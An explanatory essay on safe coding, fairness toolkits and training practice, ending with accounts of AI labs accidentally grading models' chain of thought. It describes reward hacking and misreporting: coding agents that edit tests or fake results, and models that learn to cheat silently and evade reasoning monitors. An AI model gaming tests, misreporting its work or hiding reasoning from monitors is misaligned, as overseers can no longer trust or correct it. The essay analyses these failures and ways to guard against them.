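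XSS needs more types, because the right treatment depends on where the text will go. Escaping makes an album title safe, but not a link whose address begins with "javascript:", which tells the browser to run whatever follows as code. Wang, Bangert and Kern (2021) describe six types in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, including one for page content and one for links. To create a value of one of these types, developers can write the text themselves, run untrusted text through a tool that removes anything dangerous, or use a page template that treats the text in each gap correctly.

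These rules also reject a lot of harmless code. A developer who escapes the reset code correctly by hand will still get an error. In the terms used for reviewers, the check has a very high catch rate for one kind of flaw, but also a high false alarm rate. Google found that developers accepted these errors even when nobody could show that their code was insecure, as long as the errors came quickly and were easy to fix. A false alarm from a human reviewer can mean reworking a finished change, but one from the compiler takes little more effort to fix than a typo.

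### Moving a million files

In early 2018 Google made the XSS checks compulsory for all its JavaScript, the language of browser programs. Google had over a million JavaScript files, and Wang and colleagues thought that halting new features while everyone rewrote the files would be far too disruptive, though Microsoft had accepted that kind of disruption in 2002. They exempted the old files that broke the rules, so those files still compiled, and applied the checks to new code.

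Engineers then rewrote old code where XSS had been a serious risk and left some of the rest to disappear as products changed. A tool generated the corrections where the same mistake occurred in many places. By the end of 2020 fewer than 1% of the files were still exempt, although Google had added more functions to the forbidden list in the meantime.

The compiler's error messages included a suggested fix where possible, and security engineers took turns answering questions. The engineers were busy during a company-wide clean-up in October 2018. After that they received an average of one question a week, while developers submitted about 10,000 changes a week involving JavaScript.

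Sometimes a developer needs to do something the safe functions don't allow. A data-analysis product, for example, may have to run whatever SQL commands its users type. The developer can ask a security engineer for an exemption. For JavaScript, the reviewer first makes sure that no safe function would do the job, then checks that the code is arranged to make its safety easy to confirm. Wang and colleagues counted fewer than eight requests a week on average between October 2018 and February 2019.

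For database commands and similar restricted code, one engineer handles the requests part-time for hundreds or thousands of developers. According to Google's book, reviewers do better work when requests are rare and unusual, because they can study each one and don't get bored. The library's authors also learn what to add next from repeated requests for the same thing.

Other companies may find the change harder. Wang and colleagues list what reduced the effort at Google: compulsory code review, a single shared code repository, designated owners who must approve changes to certain files, and one system that compiles everything. Kern (2024) says in *Secure by Design at Google* that converting existing code takes anywhere from modest to very significant effort.

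### Dozens of flaws, then almost none

Three applications have before-and-after counts of XSS flaws. *Securing the Tangled Web* gives the counts for the first two, and Wang and colleagues give those for the third, counting only flaws in code that runs in the browser.

| Application | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Large application that switched in early 2013 | 31 in 2012 | 4 in the year to mid-2014 |
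| Another large application, still switching | 21 | 9 |
| One of Google's most actively developed products | 10 in the year before | 2 during the year of the switch, 1 in the year after |

In about 2014, Google was finding tens of XSS flaws a year in each large application, such as Gmail. By 2024, according to *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, the yearly total was in the low single digits for all the applications built on the protected frameworks combined. A small team maintained the libraries and checks for many thousands of web developers.

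Kern gave an even lower figure in 2025, less than one report a year in total across hundreds of applications over several years. The two figures cover overlapping periods but do not quite agree, perhaps because the earlier one includes old components that were still exempt. He also wrote that nobody had reported an SQL injection flaw in more than a decade in the hundreds of applications using the safe database functions. Both flaws remained common elsewhere, and in 2023 they ranked second and third in an industry list of the most persistent software weaknesses.

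All these figures come from Google, and mostly from the people who built the system. Kern called the early counts "anecdotal only", since they also depend on the size of an application and the training of its developers. Wang and colleagues said a controlled experiment would be extremely difficult at Google's scale. The team behind the product in the last row was among the first to adopt the method, and may be unusually careful in other ways. Like Microsoft's bulletin counts, the later figures depend on outsiders, who may lose interest in XSS once it becomes rare.

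Even so, this is better evidence than any security course has produced. Wang and colleagues found that a growing share of the remaining browser XSS flaws came from old, exempt code, even as the amount of that code shrank. Better training or less interest from outsiders should have made flaws rarer in old and new code alike. Google also reports that applications built from the outset on one protected framework had about a hundredth as many reported XSS flaws as carefully reviewed applications without the safe types. Newer applications may differ in other ways, but those differences probably don't explain a hundredfold gap. Anyone can confirm the basic mechanism by trying to compile the dangerous code and seeing it fail.

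Android's developers had a similar experience with memory errors, such as the buffer overruns that Microsoft's compiler guarded against. Around 2019 they began to favour programming languages that prevent most of these errors. By 2024, memory errors had fallen from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities, although most of the code was still in the older languages.

None of this shows that Google's developers became more skilled. Wang and colleagues hoped that the error messages would teach developers about XSS, and Kern argues that such messages guide developers better than compulsory courses because they appear when needed and developers can't forget them, but neither tested what developers learned. An engineer who leaves Google for a company without these libraries might paste a reset code into a database command. The method also needs some highly skilled people. Google's security engineers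 had to work through the technical standards for web pages by hand to list every function that could run a stranger's text.

### Which alignment failures a compiler could catch

Safe Coding can replace skill only when someone can define the bad pattern precisely enough for a machine to reject it. The rule doesn't have to match the danger exactly. Google's rule for SQL forbids many harmless commands, but it works because it blocks nearly all the dangerous ones and still lets developers do almost everything they need to.

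Many security problems don't meet this condition. Google's book calls access control "tricky" because it depends on the application. A framework can require every request for a medical record to pass through an access rule, but it can't determine whether nurses on one ward should be able to read another ward's records.

Alignment failures vary in the same way. The table takes three that a coding agent might commit and suggests a rule for each.

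| Failure | A rule that a machine could enforce | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits a test so that its faulty code passes | The agent has no permission to change test files | Code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers |
| The agent reports that tests passed without running them | A separate system runs the tests and records the result | False claims about anything the tests don't cover |
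| The agent deletes a little-used feature to speed up a page | A person must approve every deletion | Any other misreading of the request |

The rule about test files is the most promising, because a computer can easily tell whether a file has changed. But an agent often has a good reason to edit a test, such as when the user has asked to change how the program behaves. At Google, security engineers had to review fewer than one JavaScript change in 1,000, whereas a person who had to approve a test edit in every tenth task might soon approve the edits without reading them. Some rules about how to train AI models are as precise as the one about test files, and a lab can build guards for them into its training code.

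Agents raise another difficulty because Safe Coding, Kern says, protects well-meaning developers from honest mistakes but gives no assurance against a programmer who is trying to get around it. That programmer could copy a stranger's text into a TrustedSqlString one character at a time, by looking up each character in a list typed into the program. Google doesn't worry much about this, because trusted developers are very unlikely to write such odd-looking code. But an agent rewarded in training for getting code to compile might well try something similar. A safeguard against agents therefore has to be somewhere they cannot change it, and someone has to look for ways around it.

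Safe types still help when AI writes the code, because the compiler applies the same rule to every author. In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Livshits (2026) argues that using AI to check AI-written code misses rarer security flaws, which a persistent attacker can find. This argument is similar to Kern's case against relying on reviewers. It supports preventing whatever flaws a machine can define, even if AI checkers become very good at finding the rest.

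A misunderstood request is much harder to prevent. Kern notes that companies usually describe what their software should do in ordinary prose, which leaves a lot out. A user who asks for a faster page probably hasn't listed the features she wants to keep. If the agent removes one, its code may still compile, pass every test and contain no forbidden function, and she will discover the mistake only by comparing the new page with what she wanted.

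## Fairness toolkits and the courses that came with them

From about 2018, technology companies released fairness toolkits, which are software that measures, and sometimes reduces, differences in how an ML model treats groups of people. Google could build its database rule into a compiler because its engineers could define a safe command, but nobody has a comparable definition of a fair model. Toolkits offer many definitions of fairness and leave the choice to the engineer, so they can't replace the engineer's knowledge the way a compiler can.

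### A loan model that passes one test and fails another

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, and 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply. Fewer people in group B would repay, perhaps because they earn less.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 600 | 300 |
| Of these, approved | 480 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
| Would not repay | 400 | 700 |
| Of these, approved | 80 (20%) | 140 (20%) |
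| All approved | 560 (56%) | 380 (38%) |

This model passes one common fairness measure and fails another. Equalised odds compares error rates, and the model meets it exactly because in both groups it refuses 20% of the people who would repay and approves 20% of those who wouldn't. Demographic parity compares approval rates, which are 56% and 38%, so the model fails by 18 percentage points.

The bank could close that gap by accepting lower credit scores from group B until it has approved 560 people in that group too. The approval rates would then match, so the model would satisfy demographic parity. But if 280 of those 560 people would default, the model would be approving 40% of the people in group B who would default, compared with 20% in group A, so it would fail equalised odds. Some of the people who default may also end up worse off than if the bank had refused them.

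Improving the model would not remove the conflict. Let t be the share of good borrowers the model approves and f the share of bad borrowers it approves. If both are the same in each group, the gap in approval rates is

$$(t - f) \times (p_A - p_B)$$

where p is the share of each group that would repay. Here the gap is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. It disappears only if both groups repay at the same rate, or if t equals f, which means the model cannot tell good borrowers from bad. A more accurate model has a larger t − f, so it would widen the gap.

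The engineer therefore has to choose a measure, and the choice depends on information a toolkit doesn't contain, such as why group B repays less often and what the law requires. She also needs the right data. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records can't show how many good borrowers it refused.

Many toolkits also include methods for reducing a gap. Some methods change the training data, for example by giving certain past applicants more weight. Others add a fairness condition to the training or adjust the model's decisions afterwards, for example by accepting lower scores from group B. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues warn in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023) that setting different thresholds for different groups is itself direct discrimination.

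### Who uses the toolkits

The two toolkits that researchers have studied most, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, are free to use. In 2022, AI Fairness 360 offered more than 70 measures of bias and nine methods for reducing it (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022, *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*). Microsoft Research started Fairlearn and later handed it over to a community of contributors. LinkedIn released a toolkit in 2020 for datasets too large for one computer. Facebook, now Meta, announced Fairness Flow in 2018 for its own product teams.

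In 2022 AI Fairness 360 had 1,600 stars on GitHub, which are roughly like bookmarks, and Fairlearn had 1,200. AI Fairness 360's chat channel had 1,220 members, and engineers mainly used it to ask for help with bugs. These numbers don't measure how many people ran either toolkit on a real product.

In *From Expectation to Habit*, Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) asked why practitioners adopt fairness toolkits. They favoured recruits who already knew about the toolkits, and 181 people answered the main questionnaire. Those who expected a toolkit to work well were more likely to intend to use one, and habit predicted both intention and use. The finding about habit is close to circular, because people who use a tool regularly will usually call it a habit. The finding about expectations is more useful and fits the spread of testing at Google, where engineers had seen tests help a struggling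 team.

### Problems that don't fit the tools

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 ML practitioners on 19 teams at ten companies and surveyed another 267. They found that the methods researchers offered often did not match the problems product teams faced. Teams working on chatbots, search engines and essay-marking software found it hard to express fairness as a difference in performance between groups. Unlike a model that only approves or refuses loans, a chatbot can demean someone in many ways, and no single error rate covers them all. Wallach, a co-author, argued that fairness tools can improve practice only if their designers understand what teams in industry need.

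Deng and colleagues observed practitioners trying to fit a problem to a fairness toolkit. They recruited people who had met fairness problems at work but had never used a toolkit, and 11 completed the study. Each spent 30 to 60 minutes building a model to predict which Portuguese secondary school students would need extra tutoring, using records of about 650 students. In an hour-long interview, participants then explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, chose one, and tried to apply it to their model while thinking aloud.

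Seven participants began by predicting a number, such as a student's grade. Both toolkits had better support for predicting categories, such as pass and fail, and five of the seven switched to that approach. Predicted grades can show which students are furthest behind, but a pass-or-fail model treats a near miss and a very low grade alike, so the school might give its tutoring to the wrong students. Only two participants objected to letting the tool determine the problem.

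Several participants liked a Fairlearn dashboard that charted the results, because they could show it to managers who don't read code, but the Fairlearn team had already stopped developing it. Better software could fix failures like these.

### Results that engineers misread

Other failures came from what the participants didn't know. Nine of the 11 identified sex as a sensitive attribute, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring such attributes. This often fails, because a model can infer much of the missing information from the remaining data. In the loan example, deleting the column that records each applicant's group would achieve little if most of group B lives in a few postcodes. The bank would also need that column to measure the gap. None of the seven considered whether other attributes might stand in for the ones they had removed.

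Most participants copied code straight from the toolkits' tutorials. Only one tried to work out what the choice of measure or attribute implied. The participants had little time and no real students depended on them, so they may be more careful at work. But when Deng and colleagues surveyed other practitioners, 14 of the 24 who answered the question said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem.

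Balayn and colleagues tested whether being introduced to a toolkit changes how people work. They interviewed 30 practitioners, ten of whom had no practical experience with fairness. These ten first explored how a hospital might predict which patients would return within 30 days. They then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a similar task about people's use of medical services. Before the tutorial, they did not naturally think about fairness. Afterwards, they discussed whether their models might be unfair, weighed fairness measures against accuracy and suggested remedies.

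No comparison group did both tasks without a tutorial, so the interviewers' questions may have had as much effect as the toolkit. One participant credited the discussion more than the tool. In the code-review experiment, a couple of sentences about security also changed what people looked for.

Some participants were alert to unfairness but did not understand their results. They ran every measure in the toolkit without considering what each one meant, then declared the model satisfactory once some figures, often chosen arbitrarily, looked good enough.

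| Experience with fairness | Participants | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Some | 9 | 4 (44%) |
| A lot | 11 | 2 (18%) |

The trend is plausible, but the groups are tiny, and the difference between the least and most experienced could be due to chance (p is about .08).

Running every measure and then picking among the results can make an unfair model look acceptable. Suppose such a model has a 20% chance of passing any one measure. If an engineer tries ten independent measures, she has an 89% chance of finding at least one that the model passes. Real fairness measures overlap a lot, so the true figure would be lower, but a toolkit with 70 measures gives her many more than ten to try.

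The choice of toolkit made no notable difference to how participants thought about harm. The researchers also saw no sign that toolkits affected whether participants considered harms outside the model's decisions, for example by asking whether a hospital should be making this prediction at all. One participant described fairness as "just a small checkbox" for many companies.

### A checklist for people without authority

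Some companies also tried checklists. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) developed one with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. After 14 interviews, they ran 27 workshops in which participants marked which items would be easy or difficult and suggested changes.

The finished checklist covers a product from the first idea to maintenance after release. Most existing AI ethics checklists used yes-or-no questions, but this one lists tasks that require discussion, such as scrutinising a plan for possible harm to different groups. It deliberately sets no numerical targets. One participant feared that teams would game any item that required a certain number, and another recalled colleagues who thought that completing a security checklist had made their software secure.

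Participants mostly hoped that a checklist would give them some standing to raise concerns about fairness. These concerns usually came from one or two enthusiasts on a team, who had no official time to discuss them. One described themselves as "the annoying squeaky wheel", and others worried that speaking up would hurt their careers. If a checklist required the whole team to discuss possible harms before a launch, nobody would have to be the person who delays it. A product manager added that when time runs short, teams first drop whatever isn't part of the official process.

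A checklist can set aside time for people to raise objections, but managers still decide whether to act on them. Many participants thought a checklist would work only if leaders made fairness a priority. They also expected some items to be hard to complete. Most said their teams lacked the resources to consult the people a product might affect, and several said their teams tracked speed or revenue after release but not fairness.

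The study collected opinions about a checklist but did not test whether using one makes products fairer. A checklist's value may also depend on how well a team adapts it. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues later studied how practitioners adapt such resources, because a resource written for every kind of product may be too general to use on any of them.

### Work that earns no credit

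The best evidence on incentives comes from Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. In late 2019 they interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency and related concerns. Eleven volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone.

Many of the volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews. Product teams measured success by figures such as clicks and time spent using a product, and most interviewees said they had no measure of what their own work achieved. When an engineer stops a biased model from reaching customers, the complaints it would have caused are never made, so the engineer cannot count them.

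Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press or the law. Some interviewees used this in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use. The researchers recruited people who were already doing this work, so they would have missed any company where nobody was doing it.

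These volunteers needed time, credit and a way to stop a release. A course on fairness measures would have done little for them, because they already knew what to look for. At a workshop on the early findings, participants recommended giving people at every level of a company the power to veto a product. Deng and colleagues' survey also suggests that pressure from above matters more than personal concern. Of 24 respondents, 22 said that demand from stakeholders was important in deciding whether to test for fairness.

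More recently, researchers have studied how to do a decent evaluation when these limits remain. For *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025), Smith, Burke and Fiesler interviewed 21 experts from universities and industry about business constraints such as competing interests. In her doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), Smith defines pragmatic fairness as the path from such constraints to an imperfect but satisfactory evaluation. For example, a bank with no data on ethnicity and three weeks until launch might compare approval rates by age and sex, and record that it could not check ethnicity.

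This is surely better than no check. But if the team under pressure to launch also decides what counts as satisfactory, a pragmatic evaluation could become another formality. The written record helps prevent this by letting someone outside the team see what the evaluation left out.

### What the courses taught

Most engineers did not learn about fairness at university. One review of nearly 200 university courses on AI and machine learning found that only 12% mentioned an ethics topic in the syllabus. Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) cite that figure in *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* and describe how people learned at work instead. They interviewed 16 AI practitioners and 24 people who had developed courses or other teaching materials, across 16 organisations.

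Some employers required training, but many practitioners taught themselves from books, online courses and whatever appeared in their social media feeds. Even their own company's materials could be hard to find. One educator said their employer had used the terms "fairness", "human-centered ML" and "responsible AI" at different times, so a newcomer might not know what to search for.

The courses focused on calculations and step-by-step procedures. They taught engineers to compare a model's performance across groups, to use toolkits such as Fairlearn, and to try to provoke harmful output from models that generate text or images. They also explained the company's principles and review procedures. At one company, employees said they knew it had AI principles but could not name one.

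Practitioners and educators wanted more material on how AI systems harm people in particular settings and how to involve the communities affected. They also wanted help with raising concerns. Educators struggled to teach people how to take a concern to a manager, and one practitioner felt unprepared even to start a conversation about responsible AI with colleagues. Courses therefore covered the calculation in the loan example fairly well, but did much less to prepare an engineer to choose between the two measures or argue for her choice.

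Part of the reason is that calculations are easy to mark. An educator can automatically check whether a student has computed an error rate correctly, but there is no answer key for whether a bank should use demographic parity. To assess this kind of judgment, some educators relied on anecdotes and testimonials. In Kirkpatrick's levels, testimonials measure reaction, while automatic marking measures learning, but only of how to calculate.

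Employers also wanted courses that were short and could reach everyone. Many educators thought people learned more from a live teacher and a small group, but self-study was cheaper to offer to thousands of employees. One suggested a five-minute video that people could absorb before getting on with their jobs. Many practitioners asked educators just to tell them what the company's review required, and some educators worried that this would encourage box-ticking.

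All the researchers worked for a large technology company at the time, and all the practitioners had some experience with responsible AI. Employees who had never taken an interest in the subject might describe the courses differently or might not remember them.

### Case studies at Meta

*Using Case Studies to Teach Responsible AI to Industry Practitioners* (Stoyanovich, Kreis de Paula and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops in which New York University's Center for Responsible AI tried to teach Meta's staff judgement directly. A pilot in early 2022 had four one-hour sessions. About 20 people came to the first, but many had dropped out by the fourth, and Meta suggested holding fewer sessions.

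In early 2023 the university therefore ran a workshop twice, each time in two two-hour sessions. Engineers, designers, lawyers and project managers spent half the time in small groups discussing a case. The first case was a system that chooses who sees housing advertisements. Some groups got a favourable handout about the system and others got a critical one. Each group listed the people the system might help or harm, then looked for ways to resolve conflicts between them. In the second session, participants discussed the automatic removal of abusive comments and wrote a case from their own experience.

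Before the workshop, 38 participants rated their own knowledge of responsible AI. Only 16 did so again afterwards, and their average rating rose from 4.84 to 6.94. All 16 agreed that case studies were an effective way to learn, and all said they felt motivated to use what they had learned at work. Their average rating before the workshop was almost the same as the full group's, so they had not started out feeling better informed than the rest. But only slightly more than half of the participants returned for the second session, and those who disliked the workshop had probably left before the second survey.

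The researchers also observed that participants used the concepts more often and reached the difficult conflicts faster as the workshop went on. This is some evidence of learning, although the researchers were judging their own teaching. Participants consistently said they had too little time to work out how to fix the problems they found, which is what they would most need to do in their jobs. Nobody followed up months later to see whether participants had done anything differently.

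Meta reorganised its teams during the collaboration, and responsibility for the project changed hands several times, which made it harder to win support across the company. Participants in the pilot had asked for examples closer to their daily work, but the university had no access to Meta's internal systems and had to build the cases from public information.

### Learning from colleagues

Discussion with other people may teach more than the material itself. Balayn and colleagues found that all ten participants who had learned about fairness through contact with researchers or with colleagues from other fields chose fairness measures to suit the case in front of them. Half of those who had learned mainly from a toolkit's code looked at every measure without thinking about its meaning, as did seven of the ten who had only just taken the tutorial.

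The type of course seemed to matter too. One participant who had trained on real cases identified several possible harms. Four others who had taken ML ethics courses that introduced toolkits did not consider any harm during the interview. The sample is very small, and people who seek out researchers to talk to may already be more thoughtful, but the results fit what the educators said about the value of discussion.

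For *The Conduit by which Change Happens*, Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025) held workshops with 21 people who teach responsible AI in industry. They found that colleagues learn from one another when they reflect on what a product might do to people and when they work out together what a company's principles mean in practice. They also found a significant gap between this kind of learning and the training companies currently offer. For example, a colleague in the lending department could tell an engineer that their bank's data leaves out everyone the bank refused, which she wouldn't learn from a video defining demographic parity.

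Learning from colleagues also has weaknesses. In the 2024 interviews, many of the people teaching their teammates did so informally, often while still learning themselves. Colleagues may disagree about what is fair, and an educator spoke of "a team lead who just shuts everyone down". Like security champions, these informal teachers depend on managers to give them time and take them seriously.

### Companies break up the specialist teams

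Several companies then dismissed the specialists who supported this work or split them up among other teams. In November 2022, about a week after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off nearly all of its team for machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the study by Rakova and colleagues, had led the team. In 2021 it tested the program that cropped photos in people's feeds and found that it slightly favoured women over men and white people over Black people. In response, Twitter started showing most photos uncropped.

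In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product teams turn the company's AI principles into designs. The team had already shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. That team had started the collaboration with New York University that ended in the spring.

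Teaching suffered as well. Some educators in the 2024 interviews had seen tutorial-writing teams laid off or merged into other teams. One felt that creating such materials was "not my job anymore".

Some of the practice survived. Fairlearn no longer depended on Microsoft alone, and Solyst and colleagues still found 21 industry educators for their workshops. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) interviewed people who lead development of recommender systems at big technology companies about how they make fairness part of their work. But *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on 26 interviews in several countries, found that although most practitioners were aware of fairness, they applied it inconsistently from project to project.

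None of these studies followed the product teams at Twitter, Microsoft or Meta after the specialists left, so they can't show whether those teams went on checking their models. Moving specialists into product teams could even help, if they keep the time and authority to work on fairness. The interviews by Rakova and colleagues suggest they often would not, because much of the work already depended on volunteers who got no reward for it.

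### Whether deployed models became fairer

None of these studies links a toolkit, a checklist or a course to fairer models in actual use. In the experiments, researchers watched people work on practice problems for an hour or two, and the interviews and surveys recorded what people said about their jobs. *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* (2025) did measure effects on models. It took practices that practitioners had recommended and applied them to a range of datasets. Their effectiveness varied with the subject and the dataset, so a course can't safely teach one remedy for every product, and a team that applies a recommended method still has to check the result.

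Outside pressure has a somewhat better record. Rakova and colleagues cite Gender Shades, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis systems and recorded how the companies responded. Such audits have sometimes led companies to change their products. An auditor can test a finished system without waiting for its engineers to learn anything, but only once the system is public and outsiders can get access to it.

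A company with many models in use could run a much better test of training. It would first choose a suitable fairness measure for each model, so that no team could pick a flattering one later. It would then randomly assign teams to three groups. The first would get a toolkit and a course, the second would get the same plus two weeks set aside to fix the problems they found, and the third would get neither until the following year. If only the second group narrowed its fairness gaps, the main obstacle would be a lack of time.

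## An AI lab breaks its own training rule by accident

AI labs have a rule against rewarding or penalising a model during training for what it writes in its reasoning. The rule is much simpler than a fairness toolkit, which requires engineers to choose among many definitions of fairness. Specialists at the labs knew the rule and the reasons for it, yet in 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that their training code had broken it.

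### Why labs leave the reasoning alone

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, in a text that researchers call the chain of thought. This text often includes what the model is about to do. A model that has to repair the function for delivery dates might write that the tests cover only three dates, so it will just return those three answers. A reader can spot the cheating more easily there than in the finished code.

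Labs train these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader (a program or another AI model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. An obvious way to discourage cheating is to deduct points when the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut.

Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point, an honest repair passes 40% of the time, and cheating always passes. Honest work then averages 0.4 points. If the grader deducts 0.8 points for mentioning a shortcut, a model that cheats openly gets 0.2 points, but one that cheats without mentioning it gets the full point. Attempts that happen not to mention the shortcut score higher, so training makes them more common even if the model never plans to deceive anyone.

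In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that having one AI model read another's reasoning during coding tasks caught far more cheating than looking only at the model's actions. When they used the same monitor to set rewards, a little training improved the model's behaviour, but with more training it kept cheating and stopped revealing its intentions. That July, researchers from several labs, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, jointly warned that developers could easily lose this way of monitoring models and asked them to consider how their training affects it. The rule was therefore still a new norm when labs trained the models they released in early 2026.

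### What happened in Google's training run

In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The run was small and did not contribute to any product. Google later used it to estimate the effect of such a penalty. The figures for that estimate come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

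During the run, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Over the same period, features of its solutions that are associated with cheating became 26% more common, and the share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored the model only by searching for those words would have concluded that it was cheating much less.

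If those features are a fair measure of cheating, combining the figures gives 126 cheating solutions at the end for every 100 at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated and mentioned it | 89 | 80 |
| Cheated without mentioning it | 11 | 46 |
| All cheating | 100 | 126 |

Silent cheating roughly quadrupled. The number of cheating cases the model mentioned fell by only a tenth, so it presumably also wrote less about the cheating in those cases.

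In a similar run after Google removed the grader's access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. The penalty may not have caused the rise in cheating, because models often find more shortcuts as training goes on.

The 11.2% also shows that the reasoning was an incomplete record even at the start. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a full and accurate account of its thinking. The rule protects useful evidence, but a model whose reasoning looks innocent may still be cheating.

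### Similar errors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's error affected models that people were using. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), the code that set rewards had access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The company blamed a technical error in three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems. The error had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

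Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thought it might have made the model somewhat better at keeping secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. When models wrote long reasoning, earlier ones succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8% of the time. A more capable model might have done better on this test even without the error.

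*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes two other cases at the company. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) With Claude Opus 4, the cause seems to have been confusion about whether Anthropic wanted to follow the rule. With Opus 4.6, a separate technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic reported this error in its documentation for Opus 4.6 but missed the much larger one in the same model, which also affected Mythos Preview.

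OpenAI found its error by building a program that detects when graders can see a model's reasoning and running it on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the company's account, published in about May 2026. One affected model was GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose system card (safety documentation) OpenAI had published on 5 March. The faulty grader had scored 1.5% of that model's attempts in training.

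OpenAI concluded that the error had probably done little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the company's measure of how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning stayed fairly constant. OpenAI did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it did retrain a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and got the same result on that measure.

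Redwood mostly agreed and said the investigation had removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. But both measurements could miss a rare effect. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. They would make up 15 of every million attempts overall, too few to show in OpenAI's measurements. A very large training run might still teach the model to stop mentioning that wish. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that this was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that the error had suppressed something of this kind.

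### Training, sampling and a guard in the code

More training for engineers would have helped most with Opus 4, since people can't follow a rule if they don't know whether it applies. For the larger Anthropic error, Redwood guesses that many groups were building training tasks in parallel, that any of these tasks could expose the reasoning, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. Redwood calls this wild speculation. If this guess is right, an engineer could know the rule and still break it, because she might not notice that her code passed the reasoning to the grader.

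Anthropic already checked its training tasks for other problems. It looked for ways to cheat and for instructions that did not match the rewards, and fixed many faults before training began. In a separate check, staff gave an early version of Mythos Preview information about how each task worked and asked whether the task might encourage a model to seek power. If that information was detailed enough, staff might have found the error by also asking whether the reward code had access to the reasoning. Code reviewers similarly found more flaws once someone had told them what to look for.

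A simpler check would be to read exactly what the grader received in a random sample of training episodes. Redwood thinks 100 episodes would probably have been enough to catch the 8% error, if the person reading them knew to look for exposed reasoning. The table gives the chance that a sample contains at least one affected episode.

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
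|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the small Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | about 30,000 |

Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the 8% error in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable check on new tasks would have taken one person about two weeks. These are outsiders' estimates, but the arithmetic supports the first. Random sampling is a poor way to find the smallest error, but checking the end of training separately would improve the odds.

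Software can also run such checks on a large scale. Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in a finished episode and grading it again. If the score changes by more than it normally varies, the grader must have had access to the reasoning. This test could easily miss an error like OpenAI's, because that grader's scores hardly depended on the reasoning. Searching the grader's input for the reasoning text would be more sensitive.

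Better still, a lab could prevent the error. Like Google's rule for database commands, this rule is precise enough for a machine to enforce. The training system could remove the reasoning before passing an episode to any grader, so the engineers who write tasks would not have to remember the rule. They could still get an exemption for a good reason, if somebody approved it.

Such a guard would protect only text that the system labels as reasoning. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's models sometimes do their thinking in the answer itself, which graders have to read. Penalties on answers can also change how a model writes its reasoning. Labs also train new models partly on the output of older ones, so a habit of leaving things out of the reasoning can pass from one model to the next. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier models. Those models had learned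 from still earlier ones that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

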